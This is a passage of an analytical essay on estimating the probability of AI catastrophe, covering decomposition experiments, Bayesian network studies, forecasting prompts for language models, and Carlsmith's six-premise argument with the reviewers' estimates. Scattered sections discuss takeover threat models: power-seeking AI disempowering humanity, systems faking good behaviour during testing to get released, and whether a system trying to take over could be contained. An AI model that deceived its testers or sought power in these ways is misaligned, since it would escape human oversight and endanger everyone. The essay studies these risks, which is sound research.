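Much of the disagreement in the parable is about an input, the probability of doom. If you put that probability, *x*, at 99%, Bostrom's simple model gives a life expectancy of 14 years after a launch, against 40 without one, so launching is the worse choice. In his timing model, it is also best never to launch if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research barely reduces it. Bostrom describes Yudkowsky as almost certain of doom, so the two could agree on all the arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions.

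Yudkowsky also uses the parable to question where *x* comes from. A surgeon can base a risk estimate on earlier operations. People who expect an asteroid to make them immortal have no such record, and their hope for immortality isn't evidence that they will get it. Bostrom's formula takes *x* as given, so it doesn't resolve this objection. But the parable gives no figure, so a reader can't tell whether Yudkowsky would launch at a 10% risk, or how much safety research would change his mind, whereas anyone can put their own *x* into Bostrom's inequality. Neither the model nor the parable provides evidence for favoring one side's *x*, which is the difficulty described in the 2026 objection to probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes.

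In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom also replies to Bostrom in prose and calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that an AI apocalypse will kill him before he reaches 65. By Bostrom's simple formula, older people should accept a higher risk, and someone with 25 years left breaks even at 98%. Someone in that position can still consistently oppose haste if he thinks a few years of safety research would greatly lower the risk, or if he refuses to judge the matter by life expectancy.

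### Numbers in public decisions

Bostrom's analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't recommend any particular policy, and in the forum version he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. A critic in the forum discussion expects people to do something worse and cite the calculation loosely to support a vague sense that faster AI development is desirable. A reply defends the exercise on the grounds that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to study one element at a time.

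Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's 2011 post and now heads the AI company Anthropic, described a similar danger in his comments on the post. He said that once people write down probabilities, they are tempted to plug them into formulas, and the caveats seem to disappear. He accepted expected value as a goal but thought explicit calculation was often a poor way to pursue it, just as simulating every elementary particle would be a poor way to explain the Second World War.

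Narayanan and Kapoor make the most direct case against using explicit probabilities in policy. They object that a numerical guess can't justify a restriction to the people it burdens. If a ministry bans the open release of AI models because its advisers put the risk at 8%, developers can't test that figure, and other advisers might have said 0.1%.

The argument for stating a probability is that a government which refuses to do so still acts as if it had one. Suppose a proposed rule would cost $50 billion and cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the government would pay $100 trillion to prevent that catastrophe for certain. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.5%. A minister who accepts those figures but rejects the rule because the probability is unknowable is acting as if it were below 0.5%. If she had to write that down, her critics could ask her why. Price makes a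 related point, that we have to work with rough estimates whenever doing nothing is just one of the options.

A number isn't reliable just because a decision implies it. The minister may also have reasons that don't fit the calculation, such as the principle that the state must justify restrictions before imposing them. Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss a catastrophic risk, because wrongly dismissing it would do so much harm. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on governments that impose restrictions, much as a criminal court puts it on the prosecution.

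How much this disagreement matters depends on the threshold. If a measure would be worthwhile even at a risk of 0.1%, a government can justify it to almost everyone without choosing between rival forecasts. If it would be worthwhile only above 30%, hardly anyone's estimate supports it. When the threshold falls inside the disputed range, as it does for the rule with a threshold of 0.5%, the decision depends on whose probability the government believes, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest. Officials can calculate the threshold before anyone estimates the probability of catastrophe, and can at least use it to show the public that the decision depends on a disputed probability.

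## Experiments on splitting questions and on using numbers

When the right decision depends on whether a probability is 0.1% or 5%, it matters whether splitting a question into parts makes people's estimates more accurate. Nobody can check this for AI catastrophe, but psychologists have tested it since the 1970s on questions with known answers. They usually give some people the whole question and others the parts, combine the answers to the parts by arithmetic, and compare the errors.

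### Estimating large numbers in pieces

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. About half of the students estimated the number directly. The others estimated the US population, the size of a family, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs each Polaroid owner used and the share that was colour film. The researchers scored each answer with an error ratio, dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1. If the true value is 50 million, answers of 5 million and 500 million both score 10.

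The split version did worse in only one of 13 comparisons, and by a trivial margin. When students estimated how many pounds of tobacco the country produced, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. Splitting hardly helped with the number of American families, which students could already estimate well. In a small side test, 11 students who had to invent their own breakdown, as people who draw maps of AI risk must, did slightly worse than 11 who were given one, though the difference could easily have been chance.

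Nearly twenty years later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested whether splitting helps only when the answer is both very large and very uncertain. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to direct or split versions of ten problems. The typical errors below are geometric means, a kind of average suited to ratios.

| Quantity | True value | Typical error, direct | Typical error, split |
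|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
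| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

Estimates of the area of the United States show how splitting a question can help. The middle half of the direct estimates ran from 10,000 to 2 million square miles, all too low. The middle half of the split estimates ran from about 2.5 million to 5.8 million, a range that includes the true figure.

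On the question about Argentine immigrants, by contrast, splitting made the estimates worse. Direct estimates mostly fell between 2,000 and 20,000, which is reasonable given the true value of 2,800. In the split version, people had to estimate a huge number, the US population, and some small fractions instead of one modest number. They typically got the population wrong by a factor of two, and the middle half of the final answers ran from 4,000 to 550,000.

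MacGregor and Armstrong report that splitting reduced the median error on the six large quantities by a factor of about 20. They got this figure by subtracting the split error ratio from the direct one for each quantity and taking the median difference, which was 19.78. Dividing the direct ratio by the split one instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold, and only three of the six results were clearly better than chance. The 1.9 for car accidents also looks too low, since the reported spread of answers for that problem implies at least 2.7. Splitting made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities, but the loss was statistically significant only for Argentine immigrants.

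They recommend splitting a question only if people are very unsure of the answer and the number is likely to have seven or more digits. The parts should also be easier to estimate than the whole, and errors in them shouldn't all go the same way. They admit the seven-digit rule is somewhat arbitrary, because the number of digits depends on the unit. The distance from New York to San Francisco has four digits in miles and nine in inches. But they give a good example of how hard very large numbers are to judge. The 1975 paper misprinted one true value, 66.5 million postcards, as 66.5 billion, and other researchers repeated the figure without questioning it.

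Splitting questions did little to reduce overconfidence. People who answered directly thought they had a 39% chance of being within 10% of the truth, but were that close 11% of the time. People who split the question thought they had a 33% chance, but were that close 9% of the time.

All these people were estimating quantities, not the probability of a unique event. Splitting the question helped most when people hardly knew whether the answer was in the thousands or the millions. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that very small numbers might also count as extreme, such as an American's chance of dying of botulism next year, which they give as one in 100 million. If so, splitting could help someone estimate the probability of a collider disaster, provided they have good figures for the separate steps.

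The question of AI catastrophe fits their conditions less well. People are unsure whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but it is hardly easier to say whether humanity will lose control of AI far more capable than itself. And if one person estimates every part, her errors are likely to share a cause. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later chapter on the subject, recommends trying several breakdowns of the same question.

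### Splitting questions about probability

In two experiments published in 1993, people gave probability distributions instead of single numbers, which is closer to the case of AI. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for five points on a distribution for each of several almanac quantities, such as the value they thought the true figure had an even chance of exceeding. One group gave these points for the quantity itself, and two others gave them for its components. Splitting did not make the distributions more accurate or better calibrated, although people said the components were easier to estimate than the whole. Finding the parts easier to estimate is therefore weak evidence that splitting has helped.

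In the same year, Hora, Dodd and Hora found instead that splitting questions gave more accurate answers. MacGregor and Armstrong note that all three quantities in that study had at least eight digits, so their rule about large numbers may explain the result. We can't infer from it what to expect for a probability of a few per cent.

Other researchers have asked for the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions in two experiments. Sometimes they gave the probability of an answer directly. At other times they gave the probability of a related event B, and the probability of the answer if B was true and if B was false. The researchers combined these using the law of total probability, making a small probability map. The combined probabilities were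 more accurate than the direct, holistic estimates, and they changed less when students took the questionnaire a second time.

A study of forecasts found no such benefit. Untrained people forecast combinations of events, and also gave the separate and conditional probabilities that determine how likely each combination is. Forecasts calculated from these probabilities were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at distinguishing likely combinations from unlikely ones. The results may differ because a related fact can help someone remember the answer to a general-knowledge question, while a forecaster has no answer to remember.

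*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a forum review, quotes a 2006 survey of forecasting research which found that only a few studies had compared split forecasts with a control group of holistic ones. The positive results it cites mostly come from extending a series of past figures, such as sales, by estimating the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. This is very different from multiplying the probabilities of events that may never happen. According to the survey, splitting can also reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if people get tired of making so many judgements.

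One commenter on the review argued that extra effort may explain some of the positive results. People who answer six questions about an event think about it for longer than people who answer one, and they might have done just as well by spending the extra time on the whole question. A fair test would give both groups the same time. The review suggests that four forecasters could run such a test in under six hours, spending 20 minutes on each of about 70 forecasts and deciding at random whether to split each one.

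### Missing branches

Experiments on *fault trees* tested whether people notice when a map leaves something out. A fault tree starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree for a car that won't start. The full version had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". People divided 100% among the branches according to how often they thought each caused the failure, and gave 7.8% to "all other problems".

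Other people saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have received about 47%, going by the answers to the full tree. It received 14%. Most of the missing share went to the causes still listed, with the battery rising from 26% to 43%. Removing the other three branches instead produced a similar result. Professional car mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches.

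Someone who lists three routes to AI catastrophe and adds a row for "everything else" will therefore probably assign that row too little probability. This makes her estimate of the total risk too low, whereas forgetting protections would make it too high. She may also exaggerate how much the listed routes matter relative to the unlisted ones, which could mislead anyone using the map to decide what to research. Informal argument has the same problem, since an essay about three dangers has no row for other dangers.

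### Unpacking an event

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained effects like this in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge descriptions of events, and a description gets more support when it mentions specific possibilities that people would otherwise overlook. If *s*(A) is the support for a description A, and *s*(B) is the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is:

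*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

*Unpacking* means replacing a description of an event with a list of the cases it covers. This usually raises the total support, even though the event is the same.

Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the probability that a death in the United States had a given cause. One group put natural causes at 58% on average. Another group gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which add up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32%, while the estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. About 92% of deaths were natural, so splitting the category made the students' estimates more accurate for natural causes and less accurate for unnatural ones.

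The same thing could happen on a map of AI risk. As an invented example, suppose someone's support for "AI causes a catastrophe" is 1 and her support for "it doesn't" is 9.

| Description of catastrophe | Description of survival | Support for each | Judged probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase | One phrase | 1 and 9 | 10% |
| Three detailed routes | One phrase | 2.4 and 9 | 21% |
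| One phrase | Three detailed routes | 1 and 18 | 5% |
| Three detailed routes | Three detailed routes | 2.4 and 18 | 12% |

She has learned nothing new between rows. Most maps of AI risk describe the ways to catastrophe in much more detail than the ways to a good outcome, so unpacking will tend to raise their totals. A sceptic's map that lists a dozen reasons why AI progress might stall has the opposite bias. The multiple-stage fallacy also lowers totals, but by adding steps that must all happen. Describing both outcomes in equal detail is a sensible precaution, though it won't cancel the bias exactly.

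Later experiments by Sloman and colleagues found that unpacking a question into unusual examples can lower an estimate instead of raising it. People gave death from disease a lower probability when the question mentioned pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis before "any other disease", apparently because those examples drew attention away from more common ones. A map that lists only far-fetched routes to catastrophe could therefore make catastrophe look less likely than a question that lists no routes.

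Political experts unpack events much as students do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that after experts had worked through detailed scenarios for a country's future, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes could add up to well over 100%. This mistake can be easy to miss in prose, but readers can see it in a map whose rows must add up to 100%.

### Tests with intelligence analysts

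Intelligence agencies also have to choose between structured methods and prose when they write about uncertain threats, and they can seldom wait for more evidence. One structured method they teach is the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the hypotheses along one side of a table and the evidence along the other, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. She then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

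Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the method in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). Some analysts had just learned the method and had to use it, while others from the same cohort used whatever approach they liked. All of them judged how likely a person was to belong to each of four tribes, given figures for how common certain traits were in each tribe. The researchers could calculate the right answers from these figures.

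The analysts who used the method were better at recognising which information was useful, but their probabilities were less consistent with each other and slightly less accurate than the other group's. Both groups showed unpacking effects. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, and averaged them across analysts. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61%. This improvement didn't require the analysts to reason better, but it did require them to give numbers, because essays can't be corrected and averaged in this way.

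The result is evidence against the assumption that every structured method improves judgement. It doesn't show that probability maps fail, because Heuer's table contains no probabilities or rules for combining them.

### Bayesian networks against a blank document

*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest published test of a probability map against prose. The test used BARD, software that guides beginners through building a Bayesian network and shows how the probabilities change with new evidence.

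*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) includes a practice problem that shows what the software does. One per cent of swimmers take banned drugs. A test detects 95% of those who do and wrongly flags 2% of those who don't. Sam, a swimmer, tests positive, which raises the probability that she cheated to 32%. A second sample is also positive, and the probability rises to 96%. Then her doctor confirms that she was taking an approved medicine that can trigger the test, and the probability drops to 49%. Most people can see that the medicine helps Sam's case, but few could work out how much it helps.

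Cruz and colleagues gave 59 people three harder puzzles of this type, with two and a half hours for each. One group used the software, and the other wrote its answers in blank Word documents after some general training in probability. Outside raters marked the reports. On the puzzles' explicit questions, the software group got 48% of the available marks and the other group got 20%. When raters also gave marks for explanation and background, the scores were 48% and 32%.

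That is a large difference, but the software may not explain all of it. People in the software group could spend 3.5 hours on training, against 1.5 hours for the others. The researchers assigned people to groups by the dates they had signed up for, which is less reliable than random assignment. The two groups also used different report templates, so the raters could see that there were two kinds of report, though they didn't know which group used which.

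The same software did well in a larger test. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, randomly assigned 256 people either to build networks in teams or to work alone with Google's office software and, if they wished, pen-and-paper techniques for probability. Over five weeks and three problems, the teams beat the individuals by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations, a very large effect. But the teams had both the software and teammates, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they couldn't afford a third condition in which teams used ordinary tools.

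People working alone also dropped out more often than people in teams. Of the 44 who started alone, 23 took part in all five weeks, compared with 145 of the 198 who started in teams. If weaker participants were more likely to leave, those who remained in the solo group were probably stronger on average than those who started in it, so the difference in dropout would be unlikely to explain the teams' lead. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research body, had planned its own trial of BARD and three rival systems, but so many unpaid volunteers dropped out that it ended the trial without useful data.

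The main obstacle to applying these results to AI is that the puzzles supplied the probabilities. Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator, which gives the right answer if you enter the right numbers. The experiments are good evidence that people combine given probabilities badly in their heads and that software can do it for them. Someone using the software to estimate AI risk would also avoid serious mistakes, such as treating two pieces of evidence as independent when both have the same source. But she would have to estimate for herself how often superhuman AI escapes its makers' control.

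No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to use either a probability map or informal argument on a question about AI risk or an anthropic question. Researchers could run one without waiting for a catastrophe by asking about events a year away, such as whether an AI developer will report a certain kind of accident. Both groups would get the same evidence and amount of time. Anthropic questions would be harder to test because researchers would first have to decide whether to score forecasts per person or per world.

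### What readers make of "very likely"

People who use informal argument still have to tell readers how probable they think something is, and readers often misunderstand them. In 1951 American intelligence analysts all agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the report, later asked them what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

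David Budescu and his colleagues tested this with reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "very likely" as a probability of more than 90% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), they surveyed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Most readers took such phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers came closer to the official meaning when each sentence also gave the numerical range. In an earlier experiment, Budescu and colleagues had found that including the range in the sentence worked better than letting readers consult a table of definitions.

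When readers interpret verbal probabilities as closer to 50% than the writer meant, they overestimate small probabilities of AI risk and underestimate large ones. If a writer calls catastrophe "very unlikely" and means 2%, many readers will think of a much higher figure. Official definitions also differ. Korb and colleagues note that American intelligence analysts are supposed to use "very likely" for 80% to 95%, so the phrase could mean 85% in an intelligence report but not in a climate report.

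These experiments are about communication, and a number can convey a bad estimate as clearly as a good one. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering further information, than those who received verbal ones. This is contrary to the common worry that numbers make decision-makers reckless. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, answering in numbers made them more overconfident, and the weakest estimators were affected most. Numbers may therefore help the reader of a probability map more than its author.

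### Splitting questions for language models

Language models make it easy to repeat such tests hundreds of times. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 the same 100 forecasting questions with 38 different prompts. One was a plain request for a probability, and the others added advice. Telling a model to break the event into parts worsened its average Brier score by 0.007, and telling it to break up the time period improved the score by 0.008, but neither difference was statistically significant. Prompting for a Fermi estimate, a rough answer built up from simple quantities, didn't help either.

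Two prompts that asked models to work explicitly with probabilities clearly worsened their scores. The first told models to start from a prior and update it on the details of the case, and it worsened scores by 0.030. It also made forecasts bolder, putting them an average of 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. The second, tested in a follow-up study with six models, came from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It asked a model to give the odds of an event, think of two or three statements that would change those odds, give new odds assuming each was true, and then settle on a final answer. This is close to drawing a small probability map, and it worsened scores by 0.023.

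The models were weak forecasters. Their average Brier scores were around 0.21, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. They also couldn't look anything up, so splitting a question couldn't lead them to new information. Prompting can affect the accuracy of better models too. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) found that most models did worse when asked to write their forecast as a fictional conversation between two famous forecasters than when they answered directly.

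In early 2026, a study that let models search the web gave a more favourable result (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*). An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions about events in late 2025. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before it answered the main question. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 when it had only the research on the main question.

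The evidence for this improvement is weaker than the word "significant" in the paper's summary suggests. When the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the 500 questions, the version with subquestions did better 94.4% of the time, just short of the usual 95% standard. The research on the subquestions also took place two days later than the rest and gave the model more to read. Extra research on the undivided question might have helped as much, and the same doubt about effort applies to the experiments on people.

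The gain came entirely from better calibration. With the subquestions, Gemini 3 Pro became slightly worse at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. The model read the subquestion forecasts and then made a holistic estimate, as a careful essayist might, rather than multiplying or adding them. The improvement is therefore better evidence for researching the parts of a question than for calculating the answer from them.

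## Published probability models of AI risk

Several people have published probability maps of AI catastrophe that show every input behind their totals. Most of the published criticism of them concerns Carlsmith's six-step argument. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates searched two forums for models of AI risk with stated steps and probabilities, and found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put different numbers into it.

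### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith asks whether humanity will permanently lose power by 2070 to AI systems with three properties. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

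| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
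| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He briefly explains most of the figures, which shows what might change them. He gives the third premise only 40%, partly because he expects ordinary testing to catch many dangerous systems before release. To pass by faking good behaviour, a system would have to care about being released and keep its deception from being noticed. He gives the fourth premise no more than 65% because he expects smaller accidents to come first and prompt some response. He gives the fifth 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the end of human control.

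Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that don't fit his premises. When he entered low and high estimates for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The updated report still prints the old credences for the premises, so readers can't tell which premises he changed his mind about, which is one of the main things a probability map should show.

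Carlsmith also tried to guard against the multiple-stage fallacy by rewriting the argument with three premises. He gave these 65%, 35% and 20%, for a total of 4.6%, which is close to the long version's 5.1% but strictly inconsistent with it. The short version doesn't require strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the long version and some others, and it can't be less probable. Half a percentage point hardly matters here, and Carlsmith says that small differences are noise.

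Another of his checks couldn't show whether the argument's layout had biased him. He restated the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe by negating each premise and subtracting each probability from 100%, which guaranteed the same total.

Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, asked reviewers for numbers in a form titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*. It explained there that it had found even rough probabilities preferable to words such as "plausible" and "significant risk". In a forum exchange about a draft, Carlsmith gave the example of the book *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom also argues in steps but doesn't assign them probabilities, so readers can't tell how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

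### Where the reviewers disagree

The reviewers included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Ten of them gave usable answers to at least five of the six premises.

| Reviewer | Possible by 2070 | Incentives | Alignment hard | Major failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
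| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
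| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the risk at 2%, but they disagree about almost everything else. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build these systems by 2070, though he thinks they would probably do enormous damage if they were hard to align. The engineer expects the systems to arrive and to be hard to align, but is optimistic that people will learn from early accidents and prevent a major failure. If both became certain that the systems would arrive by 2070 and changed nothing else, Wallace's figure would rise to 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%. This is the clearest example of a difference that the map shows and that a single number, or a word like "small", would hide.

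Thorstad's overall probability is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, mostly because he assigns a probability of 0.1% to alignment being hard and 0.5% to disempowerment. The same two premises contribute most to the disagreement among the eight other reviewers who answered all six questions. Each accounts for about a quarter of the spread in the products of their answers, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the premises' contributions add up. The arrival date accounts for a fifth and incentives for almost nothing. Agreement on whether companies will want to build such systems would therefore do little to bring the reviewers' estimates closer together.

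The answers are not independent, however. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave some of the highest probabilities for almost every premise after the first. Kokotajlo's comments suggest this is partly because much of the optimism depends on expecting "warning shots", smaller accidents that alert people to the danger. Someone who expects clear warnings and a sensible response will lower several of the later probabilities at once. Nanda wanted the map to show warning shots separately, which a Bayesian network could do.

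Multiplying Kokotajlo's six answers gives 44%, but his overall figure is 65%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and the form didn't require the overall figure to be a product. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the argument. Their combined answers to the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%, but their combined estimate of the probability that all six were true was also higher than the product, at 1%, or five times as high. Perhaps the forecasters didn't multiply their own answers, or perhaps no single forecaster gave all six of the combined answers.

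### What the numbers left to the prose

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares used the three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument and gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. Their product is 77%, about 17 times Carlsmith's 4.6%. Soares's estimate is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for the arrival date, 2.7 times for the difficulty of alignment, and 4.75 times for the chance that misaligned systems then disempower humanity.

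On the map, most of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith is in the last premise, but they had to write to each other to find the reasons for it. Soares thinks the danger comes from a system capable enough to wipe out humanity in an afternoon, for instance by designing tiny machines that spread through everyone's bloodstream. He expects such abilities to arrive abruptly, because a system that gets 90% of the way to a working design can't do 90% of what the finished machines could. Carlsmith replied that most technologies improve gradually. The first aeroplanes, for example, flew only a few hundred feet, and crossing the Atlantic took years of further work. He asked how optimistic Soares would be if AI progress were slower, or if it were harder for one system to overpower everyone else.

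None of Carlsmith's premises is about how suddenly AI will improve, although this affects several of them. If dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, developers get fewer warnings, less time to correct mistakes and less help from slightly weaker AI systems. Carlsmith discusses this in his text, but readers who looked only at his probabilities would miss it.

### Random draws from a survey

Bates thought that Carlsmith and his reviewers had paid too little attention to how uncertain each figure was. He entered his essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates. Using questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises, he surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. He left out Carlsmith's date and asked how likely catastrophe is if human-level AI is built.

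Bates then used the method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to the Fermi paradox. In each of 5,000 runs, a computer picked one person's answer to each question at random and multiplied the answers. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. His best single estimate was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% when he ignored the uncertainty.

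A smaller example shows why the results bunch at the low end. Suppose there are two steps, and for each of them one expert says 10% and another says 90%. If one answer is picked at random for each step, the four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10% because one low answer makes the product small, whatever the other answer is.

But the average of the four products is 25%, the same as if you average the answers to each step first and multiply 50% by 50%. This holds however widely the answers are spread, as long as the computer draws them independently, so uncertainty can't lower the arithmetic mean. A commenter who worked for the foundation behind the prizes put the arithmetic mean of Bates's simulated risks at 9.65%. Most of the difference between that and 1.6% comes from how Bates averaged.

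Mixing different experts' answers causes another problem. If one expert gives 10% for each of two steps and another gives 90% for each, their own products are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. The random draws also combine one expert's 10% with the other's 90%, and the resulting 9% products lower the average to 25%. Bates admits that his method is very sensitive to correlations between an expert's answers, and the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers are correlated in this way.

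The simulation also doesn't justify the conclusion that "we probably live in a low-risk world." About half of the random combinations of survey answers gave a risk below 3%. That share is the probability that the risk is below 3% only if the survey answers are a good guide to the world and each combination is equally likely to be right.

### Two ways of averaging experts

Bates used the *geometric mean of odds*. To calculate it, you convert each expert's probability into odds, multiply the odds together, take the *n*th root for *n* experts, and convert the result back into a probability.

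Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities is 25.5%. The corresponding odds are 1/99 and 1, and their geometric mean is the square root of 1/99, or about 0.1, which is a probability of 9.1%.

The right rule depends on what the two figures mean. If a fair coin decides whether you enter a world with a 1% risk or one with a 50% risk, your risk is 25.5%, and no other answer is consistent with probability theory. Suppose a bet pays you $80 if the catastrophe happens and costs you $20 if it doesn't, and that you could collect your winnings. At 25.5% you expect to gain about $5.50, so the bet is worth taking. At 9.1% you expect to lose about $11. The commenter from the foundation used a bet like this to argue that a fund deciding how to spend money should rely on the arithmetic mean.

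If the figures are two experts' opinions about the same event, however, the geometric mean has an advantage because it gives the same result whether you combine the opinions before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose both experts see evidence that triples the odds of catastrophe. Their probabilities rise to 2.9% and 75%, and the geometric mean rises to 23%. Combining the original figures first and then tripling the odds also gives 23%. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 39%, and combining first gives 51%.

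The combined estimate from Carlsmith's reviewers depends heavily on the rule used to combine their figures. These are three ways of combining the overall figures from Soares and the ten reviewers in the table.

| Rule | All eleven reviewers | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 18% | 20% |
| Median | 3.5% | 6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.4% | 7.4% |

The two highest estimates, 65% and 77%, account for most of the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is more sensitive to a single tiny estimate, and including Thorstad's cuts it to a third of what it would otherwise be. Before giving his estimate that much influence, you would want to know whether he can distinguish 0.1% from 1% when judging the difficulty of alignment.

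The commenter suggested using both rules, first combining the experts' opinions on each input geometrically, then working out the range of possible totals, and finally acting on the arithmetic mean of that range. This is sensible, though it assumes that the experts are about equally well informed. It also leaves open another commenter's doubt about whether a survey of enthusiasts deserves much weight.

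Bates replied that the choice of average mattered less to him than the distribution. He gave the example of a buyer whose new house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells the buyer that houses wired by one electrician, Smith, have a 50% risk, while other houses have a 1% risk. If the 10% estimate was right, there is roughly an 18% chance that Smith wired the house. The overall risk is still 10%, but the buyer should now find out who the electrician was before doing anything expensive.

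Bates found that the most useful thing to learn about AI risk was whether people could contain a system that was trying to take over. His self-described experts put the chance that containment would fail at about three in four, while the others put it at about one in two. Their disagreement on this question accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals. This finding is more useful than the 1.6%, and it doesn't depend on which average you choose.

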